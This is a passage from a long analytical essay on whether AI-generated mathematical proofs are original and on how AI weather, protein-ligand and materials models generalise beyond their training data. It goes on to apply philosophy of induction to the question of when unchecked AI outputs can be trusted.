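| Result | Older parts | New parts | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems 207 and 335 (AI) | Sauer's layered spaces | Their use in these problems | Combinational |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis (AI) | Two comparison methods | A sieve and a way to use both methods together | Combinational, partly exploratory |
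| Unique Games Conjecture (AI) | Codes with noise tests | The recursive code | Exploratory |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Andrew Wiles, 1995) | A link between the theorem and elliptic curves | A way to show that two algebraic structures match | Exploratory |
| Three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture (Grigori Perelman, 2002–2003) | Richard Hamilton's method of smoothing a space | Quantities that control where the smoothing breaks down | Exploratory |
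| Which equations have solutions in radicals (Évariste Galois, around 1830) | Rearrangements of an equation's solutions | The group of symmetries as an object of study | Transformational |

Wiles and Perelman relied heavily on other people's ideas, yet nobody dismisses their proofs as mere recombination. If the same standard applies to machines, an AI proof isn't unoriginal just because it contains older ideas. The human proofs in the table are also among the most celebrated in mathematics. Most research papers would rank lower, and many would fall in the same category as the solutions to problems 207 and 335.

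Galois began with an old question about formulas for solving equations, but his idea of a group changed what mathematicians studied afterward. The AI proofs have not yet been shown to do this. Mathematicians took decades to appreciate the importance of Galois's idea, so nobody could expect to identify a comparable one in the AI proofs after two months.

The Unique Games code is the most plausible candidate for Boden's transformational category. Moshkovitz wondered how the proof could use earlier work despite known impossibility results. If the code gets around one of those results by dropping an assumption that everyone had made, and other researchers then use the same approach elsewhere, it would come closer to being transformational. If it works only for this theorem, "exploratory" is probably the right description.

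### Solving problems and creating concepts

Those who think the models only recombine existing ideas can cite the best-understood proof. Number theorists expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to require a new concept, but they found that this one combines old ideas in a new way. Proponents of this view can also argue that a model trained on far more papers than any person could read has a large advantage in finding such combinations, even if it cannot form concepts. The same model failed on about 91 per cent of the problems, which may include the ones where old ideas were not enough.

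They can also argue that OpenAI tested the wrong ability, because people chose the problems and stated them using concepts that other people had invented. Wilton describes open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, notes that mathematicians must also work out what the good conjectures are. Bernhard Riemann's most famous contribution to number theory was of this kind. In 1859 he connected the primes to the zeros of the zeta function and conjectured where those zeros lie, without proving it. A model could solve every problem on OpenAI's list without being able to recognize that those zeros were worth studying.

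The opposing argument is that experts had most of these parts for years and did not put them together. If recombining known ideas is enough to prove most of what the best mathematicians have failed to prove, then calling it "only" recombination greatly understates it. Also, not all the expert accounts describe old techniques. Moshkovitz's account of the new code is one exception. Another is Aaronson's report that the model's faster method for multiplying matrices takes a completely different approach from the one used for earlier records. That approach could still have precedents elsewhere in mathematics, and Aaronson was writing when almost nobody had understood any of the proofs.

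Solving problems and creating concepts are also hard to separate, since Galois created a concept by working on a problem that others had posed. The release can't show that the model is unable to form good conjectures, because OpenAI asked the model to solve existing ones. Sauer warns his colleagues against retreating to whatever abilities still seem uniquely human, because he expects their role would then keep shrinking.

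The argument that the release did not test whether models can create conjectures is sound, but it doesn't show whether they can. Expert accounts describe mostly old methods in the quasi-Riemann proof and an apparently new one in the Unique Games proof. The great majority of the 372 results have no comparable account.

In future accounts, it may be harder to say what counts as training material. One of the October proofs concerns whether an algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. The usual plan was to define the whole numbers within the fractions, which would let mathematicians apply the negative answer known for whole numbers since 1970. Leech and colleagues report that the model's proof avoids this step and depends on two other new results from the same release. Those results may combine older methods, but neither was already in the literature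 for the model to reuse.

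## Scientific predictions tested far from the training data

The accuracy of a rain forecast is easier to judge than the novelty of a proof, because somebody can measure the rain, while specialists can read a proof closely and still disagree about how new it is. Researchers can also test a model on part of an existing record that they kept out of its training data. Both methods let them compare the model's errors close to the training data with its errors far away. The comparison helps users decide how much to trust an unchecked prediction, because they can often tell how unusual the case is but not how wrong the prediction is.

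Most of these tests use inputs that are out of distribution. The convex hull of the training data does little to help sort them, since nearly every input with this many dimensions lies outside it. Researchers therefore need another measure of distance, and some measures predict errors much better than others.

### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather produced by the European forecasting center ECMWF. A typical model learns to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead, and forecasters feed its output back in to forecast further ahead.

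Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed the strongest storms from this record and trained FourCastNet on the rest. Stronger cyclones have lower central air pressure, so the researchers removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This excluded roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data, so they also trained a control version with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times from different random starting points. They then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, which the researchers treat as Category 5.

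The control version forecast these storms about as well as a version trained on all the data, although both made them somewhat too weak. In the version trained without strong storms, the typical forecast stopped strengthening near 988 hPa and barely went below 980. None of its forecasts reached the lowest pressures that occurred, and the few that got down to 970 hPa did so only because the calculation had become unstable. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the model weakened it. Marcus's networks made a similar mistake when they were given 15 and returned 14.

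Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. All three versions had similar accuracy on global weather and on weaker cyclones, and the version trained without strong storms predicted the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the full version.

The results were much better when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions forecast that every test storm in that basin would strengthen, and for many storms the predicted pressure fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the western Pacific, the forecasts were about as good as those of the full version. This is compositional generalisation, because the training data included the western Pacific and strong cyclones elsewhere, but no strong cyclones in the western Pacific.

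The failed version's training data still included storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from condensing water vapor, while storms farther from the equator mostly depend on contrasts between warm and cold air. Pressure and wind are also much less closely linked in storms outside the tropics. The model could apply what it had learned about one kind of storm to a new place, but not to another kind of storm.

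Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet because retraining it takes little compute. They expect the same limit in newer models that learn the same way, but did not test any. Newer models do forecast strong cyclones much better. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, trained Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Its wind speed forecasts three days ahead were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of the leading specialized physics model in the United States, a gain that had previously taken about ten years. This result agrees with the 2025 experiment, in which FourCastNet also did well if it had trained on strong storms. However, it does not show how well WeatherNext Cyclones would forecast a storm stronger than any of the cyclones in those records.

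A model can also forecast winds that are too weak because it has accurately learned from flawed data. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that a Google DeepMind model called FGN predicted the positions of cyclones better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated their peak winds. The ERA5 training data also underestimate cyclone winds, and the range of intensities in the model's forecasts stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on better data.

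### Unprecedented rain in Dubai

In April 2024, about 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours on the area around Dubai, according to ERA5. The highest figure for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead.

In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that GraphCast had learned from similar storms in other parts of the world, some of which brought more rain. To test this, they trained GraphCast further on altered data in which no such storm outside Dubai brought more than 30 mm in 12 hours, leaving the Dubai data unchanged. The new forecast for Dubai was only slightly above 30 mm, although the predicted location was still correct.

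This shows that rain elsewhere affects the forecast for Dubai, but it is weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate from lighter rain. The researchers replaced the heavy storms with false examples, rather than removing them as they had in the cyclone experiment. Even a model capable of extrapolating would have learned from these examples that rain of this kind stops at 30 mm.

GraphCast also underestimated some extreme precipitation inside its training range. For five storms that each brought more than 90 mm in 12 hours, it predicted between 30 and 60 mm, even though the training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. The researchers attribute this partly to the model's tendency to blur small-scale features. A model can therefore underestimate an extreme for reasons other than a failure to extrapolate.

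### Record-breaking heat

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models on a much larger set of extremes in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They found the highest temperature from 1979 to 2017 for each small area of land in each calendar month, then collected 162,751 cases from 2020 that exceeded these records. These cases are therefore also outside the convex hull.

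The AI models mostly did better than ECMWF's physics-based forecast on ordinary temperatures, but worse on record-breaking ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature exceeded the previous record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reply that even an ideal forecast can produce this pattern. The three AI models learned to predict the average of all the outcomes that could follow from today's weather. Suppose a day's temperature departs from normal by the sum of two amounts, one predictable and one not. Both follow a bell curve, with standard deviations of 3 and 1 degrees. The best forecast of the average is the predictable amount. But among days that turn out to be x degrees above normal, the unpredictable amount averages

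x × 1² / (3² + 1²) = x/10.

The ideal forecast is therefore too low by 0.8 degrees on days that are 8 degrees above normal, and by 1.2 degrees on days that are 12 degrees above. The error grows linearly because the researcher has selected the days that turned out hot. A physics-based forecast has less of this problem because it calculates one possible course of the weather instead of an average.

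To address the selection problem, Zhang and colleagues also compared the models on cases where both forecasts predicted a record, and the physics-based model still did better. But Van Velthoven and colleagues found that changing only the data set used as the truth can reverse the ranking of models for 2020.

A fairer test uses models that produce many possible forecasts, so that researchers can check how much probability the models assigned to a record. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four such AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in 2022, using records from 1979 to 2021. No model had trained on data from after 2021, so every new record was outside the range of its training data for that place and month. The AI models did better for heat and cold at almost every margin and forecast length. Their advantage for heat grew with the margin, partly because the physics-based ensemble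 predicted too many extreme records. For wind, their advantage shrank as the margin increased.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found similar results for heat in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. Between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2, the best of the AI models. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to between 9 and 16 per cent, though the AI models still scored better on broader measures of accuracy.

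These findings probably do not conflict with the cyclone experiment. A record temperature for one place in March may be ordinary for a nearby place, or for the same place in May. The models could therefore have learned about such heat from other places or months, as they learned about strong cyclones from other oceans when the training data lacked them in only one.

### Ligands in altered binding sites

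Drug designers need to know how a small molecule, called a ligand, fits into a pocket on a protein. AlphaFold 3 and similar models predict the structure of the two together. A prediction usually counts as correct if the ligand's atoms are within about 2 ångströms (slightly more than the length of a typical chemical bond) of their measured positions. AlphaFold 3 achieved this for about 81 per cent of the complexes in a standard benchmark, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier method, according to Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*.

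An overall score can hide how similar the test cases were to the training data. In *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) introduced Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 protein-ligand complexes released after the models' training data ended. A recent complex may still be nearly identical to an old one, so they scored each from 0 to 100 by how closely its ligand and pocket matched those in the training data. The version on Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page divides 2,073 complexes into eight similarity bands, and only 331 complexes score below 40. A model that got all 331 wrong and all the others right would still have an overall accuracy of 84 per cent.

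Škrinjar and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models. According to a review on PREreview, accuracy fell significantly for complexes less like those in the training data. They conclude that the models largely memorize ligand positions. The problem was worst for ligands that appeared in only one pocket in the training data, and somewhat milder for those that appeared in many.

Similarity alone can't establish memorization, because unfamiliar complexes may also be harder for other reasons. Masters and colleagues avoided this problem by altering familiar complexes so that the correct prediction changed. In one test, they used CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP in three ways. One version used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the contacts that held the ATP in place.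 Another filled the binding pocket with a bulky amino acid, and the third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

All four models still placed the ATP in or near the old pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping. But in physical simulations, the chance of finding the ATP in the pocket was 61 per cent for the original protein, 42 per cent for the glycine version and zero for the other two. The glycine version is therefore a weak test, since ATP might still bind to it, but the models clearly failed on the other two.

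Masters and colleagues then altered the pockets of 285 complexes and repeated the test with AlphaFold 3. More than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position.

They suggest that the cause lies in the models' inputs. Before making a prediction, most of these models search databases for related proteins. Changing 11 of the roughly 300 amino acids in CDK2 hardly affects that search, so the model receives almost the same information. By this measure the altered protein is very close to the training data, but the few amino acids that changed determine whether ATP binds.

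The models did respond to some changes. In another test, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a sugar one at a time to weaken its binding. One model, Chai-1, moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first group was added. The researchers describe this as the expected response, but in their own simulations the sugar was still bound 81 per cent of the time with one added methyl group and 6 per cent with two.

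*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) extends the idea to whole proteins. It replaced between 5 and 70 per cent of the amino acids in 200 proteins, choosing the most disruptive substitutions, and reports that the predicted structures stayed the same when physically they should have changed. AlphaFold 3 and the other models that Masters and colleagues tested date from 2024, so these failures are not evidence of a limit on the newest models.

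### Materials with an element left out

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests in which they left one group of materials out of the training data and then predicted that group's properties. A group might be every material containing magnesium, or every crystal with a certain symmetry. The main property was formation energy, the energy gained or lost when a material forms from its elements. The correct answers came from quantum-mechanical calculations, not laboratory measurements.

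The models did well on most of these tests, though many researchers would call all of them extrapolation. Li and colleagues measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. When they left out one element at a time, their best neural network scored above 0.95 for 85 per cent of the elements. A much simpler method based on decision trees did so for 68 per cent. The neural network also scored above 0.95 every time they left out one of the detailed symmetry classes. Two nearly identical crystals can belong to different classes, because a slight distortion can change the symmetry.

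The models did badly on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. For oxygen compounds, the neural network's estimates were consistently too high, but their correlation with the true values was 0.9, so the network could still rank the compounds fairly well.

More training data sometimes made the predictions worse. In one database, the error on hydrogen compounds increased fivefold when the researchers raised the number of training materials without hydrogen from 10,000 to a million. The error on materials like those in the training data kept falling, so a developer who looked only at that error would have thought the model was improving.

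### Which measures of distance predicted the errors

To explain why most of their tests were easy, Li and colleagues measured how densely the training data covered the area around each new material. They compressed the neural network's features for each material into a position on a two-dimensional map, placed a small bell-shaped hill at the position of every training material, and added up the heights of the hills at each new material's position. A new material counted as outside the training data if this total was below a fixed threshold. The calculation does not require the right answers, so a user could do it before trusting a prediction.

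| Left out of training | New materials in well-covered regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | 76% | Much lower R² outside these regions |
| Oxygen | 13% | R² above 0.9 inside, near 0 outside |
| Hydrogen | 13% | R² of 0.8 inside |
| Materials with five or more elements | 92% | Smaller errors than on familiar materials |

The map suggests that nearly all the test materials with five or more elements resemble simpler ones in the training data, and that the test therefore measures interpolation in roughly the manifold sense. Earlier researchers had presented success on these materials as an ability that emerges in large models.

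Density predicted errors well on average but less well for individual materials, some of which had large errors in well-covered regions. Two-dimensional maps can also make extrapolation look like interpolation, as Balestriero and colleagues found with the corners of a cube. But the link between density and error suggests that this map kept enough relevant information to be useful. Weighted conformal prediction also depends on how common an input was among the checked cases, so it would need a similarly good description of the inputs.

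Disagreement among several models is another common warning sign, but it failed in the cyclone experiment. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, Sun and colleagues combined five trained copies of FourCastNet with 51 slightly different starting conditions, giving 255 forecasts. When the copies were trained without strong storms, all 255 forecasts showed Lee weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hPa for five days. Lee became a Category 5 hurricane. The five copies started training from different random points, but their forecasts shared the same error because the same storms were missing from all their training data.

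Disagreement among predictions is a better guide to their error on familiar kinds of cases. Alet and colleagues found that the spread of WeatherNext Cyclones' track forecasts was close to the size of their errors for most forecast lengths.

Comparing models that work in different ways is also more informative. Zhang and colleagues found that their AI models tended to err on the same records, possibly because they had learned from the same data. By contrast, the errors of WeatherNext Cyclones were no more closely related to those of physics-based models than the physics-based models' errors were to each other. Adding WeatherNext Cyclones to a standard average of forecasts improved the predicted tracks by 28 per cent on average. Disagreement between an AI model and a physics-based model about an unusual storm is therefore a useful warning, and agreement between them is better evidence than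 agreement among copies of one model.

A model's confidence score can also be a poor guide to whether its prediction is right. When Masters and colleagues altered the binding sites, AlphaFold 3 left the ligand in place about as often when its confidence was high as when it was low. Among complexes with a score above 80 out of 100, between 42 and 52 per cent kept the original ligand position, depending on the alteration.

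### What the successful transfers had in common

Performance collapsed when the training data lacked all strong cyclones, when researchers altered the binding sites, and for compounds of a few elements left out of training, such as hydrogen. It held up for storms in a new ocean, most heat records, and compounds of most other left-out elements. In the clearest successes, the training data contained the relation that determined the answer, but in another setting, and the model's inputs described both settings similarly.

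The materials study shows why it matters how elements are described. Most of its models represented an element by properties such as its position in the periodic table and its electronegativity, which is how strongly its atoms attract electrons. Magnesium lies between sodium and aluminum in electronegativity, so a model trained without magnesium can still place it among the elements in its training data. One model instead used written descriptions that identified each element only by its symbol. It did well on familiar materials but was the worst model in most of the tests on an element left out of training.

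Even a small data set can be enough with suitable descriptions. Li and colleagues took about 1,200 structures made from six neighboring metals, chromium to copper, and left out one metal at a time. The decision-tree method scored between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.93 when no metal was left out.

The altered binding sites show that a description can also mislead. The database search produced nearly the same description for the original and altered proteins, even though they differed at the binding site, the one place that mattered. Greater similarity by that measure would have made the wrong answer more likely.

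It can be hard to tell in advance which similarities matter. Meteorologists could have explained why storms outside the tropics are a poor guide to tropical cyclones. But when Li and colleagues compared the elements their models predicted badly with those they predicted well, no single property fully explained the difference. Strong attraction for electrons alone doesn't explain the failures with fluorine and oxygen, because chlorine and bromine also attract electrons strongly, and the neural network predicted their compounds with R² above 0.96.

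## What each answer implies for trusting unchecked outputs

Philosophers of science have long asked which similarities justify a prediction. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) compares inferring from some samples of the element bismuth that all bismuth melts at 271°C with inferring from some samples of wax that all wax melts at 91°C. Only the inference about bismuth is safe, because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

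Norton concludes that no universal pattern of reasoning justifies inductive inferences, which go beyond their evidence. Each one needs support from a fact about its subject, and such facts hold only in particular domains. Even the rule that samples of an element share a melting point has exceptions, because some elements, such as sulfur, exist in several forms that melt at different temperatures.

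People say that AI models interpolate, always extrapolate, recombine, or create something new, and then conclude from this how far to trust an answer nobody has checked. Each conclusion also depends on a fact about the domain that the description of the model doesn't include.

### If models only interpolate

The inference from interpolation to trust is:

- Premise: The model was right about the checked cases.
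- Premise: It can fill gaps between known cases but cannot go beyond them.
- Conclusion: Trust its answer if checked cases surround the new one, and not otherwise.

Checked cases on either side of an unchecked one support an inference about it only if the quantity changes gradually between them. For example, a kilogram of water takes up about 1.09 liters at −5°C, as ice, and 1.00 liters at 5°C. A model that drew a straight line between these points would predict 1.04 liters at 1°C. The true figure is 1.00, because the ice melts at 0°C and its volume drops abruptly.

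Reliable predictions don't always need surrounding cases either. A chemist can predict the melting point of bismuth from a new mine, however remote, because the mine's location doesn't affect it. FourCastNet likewise forecast strong cyclones in an ocean where its training data contained none. This could count as interpolation under a suitable description of storms, but knowing which description is suitable still requires domain knowledge.

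### If every new case is extrapolation

If nearly every input lies outside the convex hull, an optimist can argue:

- Premise: Nearly all the model's past successes were extrapolations.
- Premise: There have been a great many of them.
- Conclusion: It will probably succeed at this extrapolation too.

By Norton's test, "extrapolation" is a word like "wax". It covers both a photograph of a slightly unusual dog and a cyclone stronger than any on record, which no general fact about extrapolation makes alike. Some measures of distance from the data did predict errors, such as how densely the training data covered the area around a new material. A skeptic would therefore be right that falling outside the hull predicts nothing, since it applies to every case, but wrong to conclude that we should ignore distance from the data altogether.

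The optimist relies on what the philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries*, calls simple induction, which means carrying a finding over to a new population unless there is a specific reason not to. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out the odd consequence that extrapolation becomes easier to justify the less we know, because we then know of fewer reasons against it.

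The obvious remedy, confirming that the new case resembles the old ones in the relevant respects, leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. We extrapolate because we cannot study the new case directly, but to establish that it is similar enough, we seem to need the knowledge we hoped to get by extrapolating.

Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of a process where an important difference is likely. Aflatoxins, which are poisons from molds, cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice. They could not ethically give aflatoxins to people to see which animal was the better guide, so they compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively while rats and humans did not, so rats were the better model for humans.

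The same approach would have helped with the altered binding sites, because a chemist who traced how ATP binds would compare the amino acids that touch it instead of the whole protein. But the chemist must already know which stage matters, so this method helps little with a process nobody understands. Trott concludes from the book that many extrapolations in biology and social science are probably premature.

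Optimists can also argue that training favors simple rules, and that simple rules tend to hold in new domains. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, find a gap in this kind of argument, even for new cases from the training distribution. In learning theory, when a method chooses from a limited class of models, its training error is provably a good guide to its error on new data from the same distribution. But they know of no comparable theorem about an individual simple model selected from an enormous class. Calling a model simple therefore does not replace evidence that simple rules work in the domain in question.

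One response they discuss, which is close to Norton's view, is to look for such evidence domain by domain, for example in the statistics of natural images. This may be hard in practice. Sterkenburg had already noted in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) that deep learning developers choose designs largely by trial and error, without a good understanding of which rules those designs favor.

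*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) takes the opposite position, that explaining generalization requires a universal account of induction, because the necessary assumptions become more complex and harder to defend in advance as people apply machine learning to more general problems. This is a fair point about language models, since nobody could list the facts that justify their answers on every subject. But someone deciding whether to trust a prediction about one alloy would still need the facts about that alloy, even with an explanation of why models usually succeed.

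### If models recombine known parts

Recombination suggests a more reassuring argument:

- Premise: Each part of the output was correct in the material it came from.
- Premise: The output contains nothing else.
- Conclusion: The output is correct.

Textbooks give the formula 1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), and many also discuss the sum 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + …, in which r is 2. Applying the formula to this sum gives a total of −1. Neither part is wrong, but the formula holds only when r is between −1 and 1.

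A conclusion about a new combination of known parts can be safe if we know how the parts combine. In Newton's theory, the gravitational pulls of several bodies add up, so astronomers could calculate the effect of arrangements that nobody had observed. Norton mentions the discovery of Neptune, whose position astronomers worked out from disturbances in the motion of Uranus. Pharmacologists have no such law for drugs, and two drugs that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Even testing every pair can miss an effect that requires three parts at once, like the surcharge that nobody could have inferred from the seven known prices.

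Knowing that an output is a recombination is therefore no reason to trust it, but it helps a reviewer decide what to check. If the parts are standard, most of the risk is that the output uses one where the conditions for using it don't hold.

### If an output contains something new

Novelty seems to leave nothing to go on:

- Premise: We trust an answer because the model was right about others of the same kind.
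- Premise: This answer is of a new kind.
- Conclusion: We have no reason to trust it.

Norton's theory appears to support this, since it allows no inference about the new kind until someone learns a fact about it. In *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, Peden (2021) considers Richard Dawid's objection that some inductions seem reasonable even though no local fact could justify them. Dawid suggests a limited role for such "raw induction", while Peden defends Norton. Even if Dawid is right, few engineers would want to rely on raw induction when a structure's safety depends on it.

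The second premise is weak because a result can be new in one respect and familiar in others. A new alloy consists of known elements, and a laboratory can test its strength on the same machine it uses for steel. Nobody had found a planet by calculation before Neptune, but astronomers could check the predicted position with a telescope. If a new idea has consequences of a familiar kind, people can test those consequences without any precedent for the idea.

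Even if nobody can test the consequences of an output, the source's track record gives some reason to trust it. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody could follow. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, agree with Burge that a strong enough track record would be a good reason to believe the genius's next claim, but they do not think this belief would amount to mathematical knowledge.

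### A reliable method or independent evidence

Scientists already rely on computer simulations with more steps than anyone could follow. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that this is justified if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning it produces trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism and describe four sources of evidence for reliability. Researchers can test whether the program solves its equations correctly and its results match measurements, and they can check whether differently built models agree with it. They can also consult the history of similar methods, including failures, and the judgment of experts. Durán has since extended the view to a broader range of algorithms.

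Durán and Formanek borrow an illustration from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a reliable espresso machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine had made today's by luck. But we could not infer that the machine makes good tea. They themselves warn that a method with a successful history in one domain may be unreliable in a completely different one.

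It can be unclear which accuracy rate applies to a new case. Suppose a model got 980 of 1,000 checked cases right (98 per cent), but only 5 of the 20 unusual ones (25 per cent). To choose between these rates, a user has to decide whether the new case is unusual in a way that matters, which again takes knowledge of the domain.

Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that a track record alone cannot justify trust in a deep learning model. Models that do equally well on test data can behave very differently in use, and developers struggle to tell which will fail because nobody can read a network's rules. Duede also argues that extreme events are often more common in real data than under a bell curve, so tests may underestimate the risk.

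The argument about extreme events is weaker if all that matters is how often the model is right. If the model makes no errors on 1,000 random cases, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 0.3 per cent. This is true however many kinds of rare case there are, provided new cases come from the same distribution. The argument is much stronger if a single error can be enormous, as in a flood forecast, or if the distribution changes.

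Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in trusting these models, though on a basis that philosophers have yet to work out. He also holds that a model's opacity doesn't matter when someone can verify its output independently. Duede and Davey mention a case in which a neural network helped mathematicians link algebraic and geometric properties of knots. The network predicted an algebraic property from geometric ones with about 78 per cent accuracy, which suggested a connection. The mathematicians worked out which geometric properties mattered and stated a conjecture. They found counterexamples, corrected the conjecture, and proved the corrected version without relying on the network.

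Which approach is better depends on whether people can wait to check an output before acting on it. A model that suggests ideas for testing only has to be right often enough to justify the cost of the tests. If 1 suggestion in 20 works and each test costs $1,000, each success costs $20,000 on average. But a coastal town can't wait to see whether a hurricane forecast was right before it evacuates, so it has to rely on the forecasting method's record with similar storms.

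### Outputs that carry their own evidence

How much a user must trust the model depends on what the output lets other people check.

| Output | What people can check before relying on it | What they must still judge or trust |
|---|---|---|
| Lean proof | Every logical step, by computer | Whether the formal statement says what they meant |
| Constructed object, such as a set of points | Whether it has the required properties | Whether a better one exists |
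| Written proof | Each step, if experts have time | Any step that nobody has read |
| Predicted strength of an alloy | The strength, if a laboratory makes the alloy | The prediction itself, if no laboratory does |
| Storm forecast | Little until the storm develops | The forecast |

Duede and Davey give an example of the second kind. A language model wrote programs that produced a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid where no three points add up to zero modulo 3. The previous record was 496. Any two points determine the third that would complete a forbidden triple, so a computer can verify the set by checking all 130,816 pairs, regardless of how the model found the points.

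The same is true of a Lean proof. Duede and Davey argue that a proof checker performs each step as a person would, only faster, so people who accept the result are relying on the checker, not the model. They conclude that people can gain mathematical knowledge this way, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read. Duede and De Toffoli later argue that such results are not proofs because they give no insight. The two views are compatible, because we can know that a theorem is true without understanding why.

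If the model only reports that a theorem is true, the user must again rely on its record. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any map by using a computer to check 1,834 particular graphs. Duede and Davey imagine a neural network doing this check instead. Suppose the network had classified 10,000 test graphs without a mistake, which puts its error rate below about 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the error rate were 0.03 per cent and errors were independent, the network would have only a 58 per cent chance of being right about all 1,834 graphs, even if they resembled the test graphs.

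Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement means what people wanted to prove. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. They formalize this as the statement that, for every number n, there are primes p and q greater than n that differ by at most 2. Lean would accept a very short proof, because the statement allows p and q to be the same prime.

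In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) compares this kind of translation to early programming. John von Neumann expected turning informal instructions into machine code to be mechanical work for low-skilled staff, but it required highly skilled specialists.

Checking the statement is still far less work than checking the proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, but a reviewer only has to read the statement, the definitions it depends on, and the list of axioms the proof uses. For a famous problem, many of these definitions are already in a shared library that mathematicians have used for years. The check is harder when the theorem is about objects the model defined, because the definitions may be long and nobody has experience with them.

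### An argument with 300 unchecked steps

More than half of OpenAI's October results came without a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI soon withdrew three of its proofs. Suppose a written proof has 300 steps, each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, and errors are independent. The chance that every step is right is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent. If each step were 99 per cent reliable, the chance would be only about 5 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of the whole proof, we would need each step to be about 99.997 per cent reliable.

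Errors are probably not independent, because a model that misremembers a lemma is likely to get it wrong every time. This kind of dependence raises the chance that the whole proof is right. If the 300 steps consist of 30 lemmas used ten times each, and a step fails only when the model has the lemma wrong, that chance is 0.999³⁰, or 97 per cent. However the errors are related, the chance is between 70 per cent, when no two errors occur in the same proof, and 99.9 per cent, when all of them occur together.

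Dependence does more harm when a second model reviews the proof. A reviewer that catches 90 per cent of the errors, whatever their cause, would raise the 74 per cent to 97 per cent. But if half of the errors come from misconceptions that both models share, and the reviewer misses all of those, the figure rises only to 85 per cent. The five copies of FourCastNet that all forecast that Hurricane Lee would stay weak shared an error of this kind.

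Durán and Formanek likewise stress that agreement between models is good evidence only if the models are sufficiently different. In their example, one simulation of an epidemic in Italy modelled individual people, and the other modelled whole populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak but differed by 5 to 10 per cent on how many people it would affect.

The 99.9 per cent figure is more doubtful than the independence assumption. Someone would have to estimate it from steps that people have already checked, and most of those are routine. Suppose that 297 of the 300 steps are routine and certainly right, while the other three combine methods that nobody has combined before, each with a 10 per cent chance of error. The average reliability is still 99.9 per cent, and the whole proof still has about a 73 per cent chance of being right. But a reviewer could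 remove all the risk by checking those three steps. If all 300 steps were equally risky, checking three would raise the chance only from 74.1 to 74.3 per cent.

These figures also differ from the chance that the theorem is true. An invalid proof can have a true conclusion, and mathematicians can often repair a faulty step.

### Staying within a validated domain

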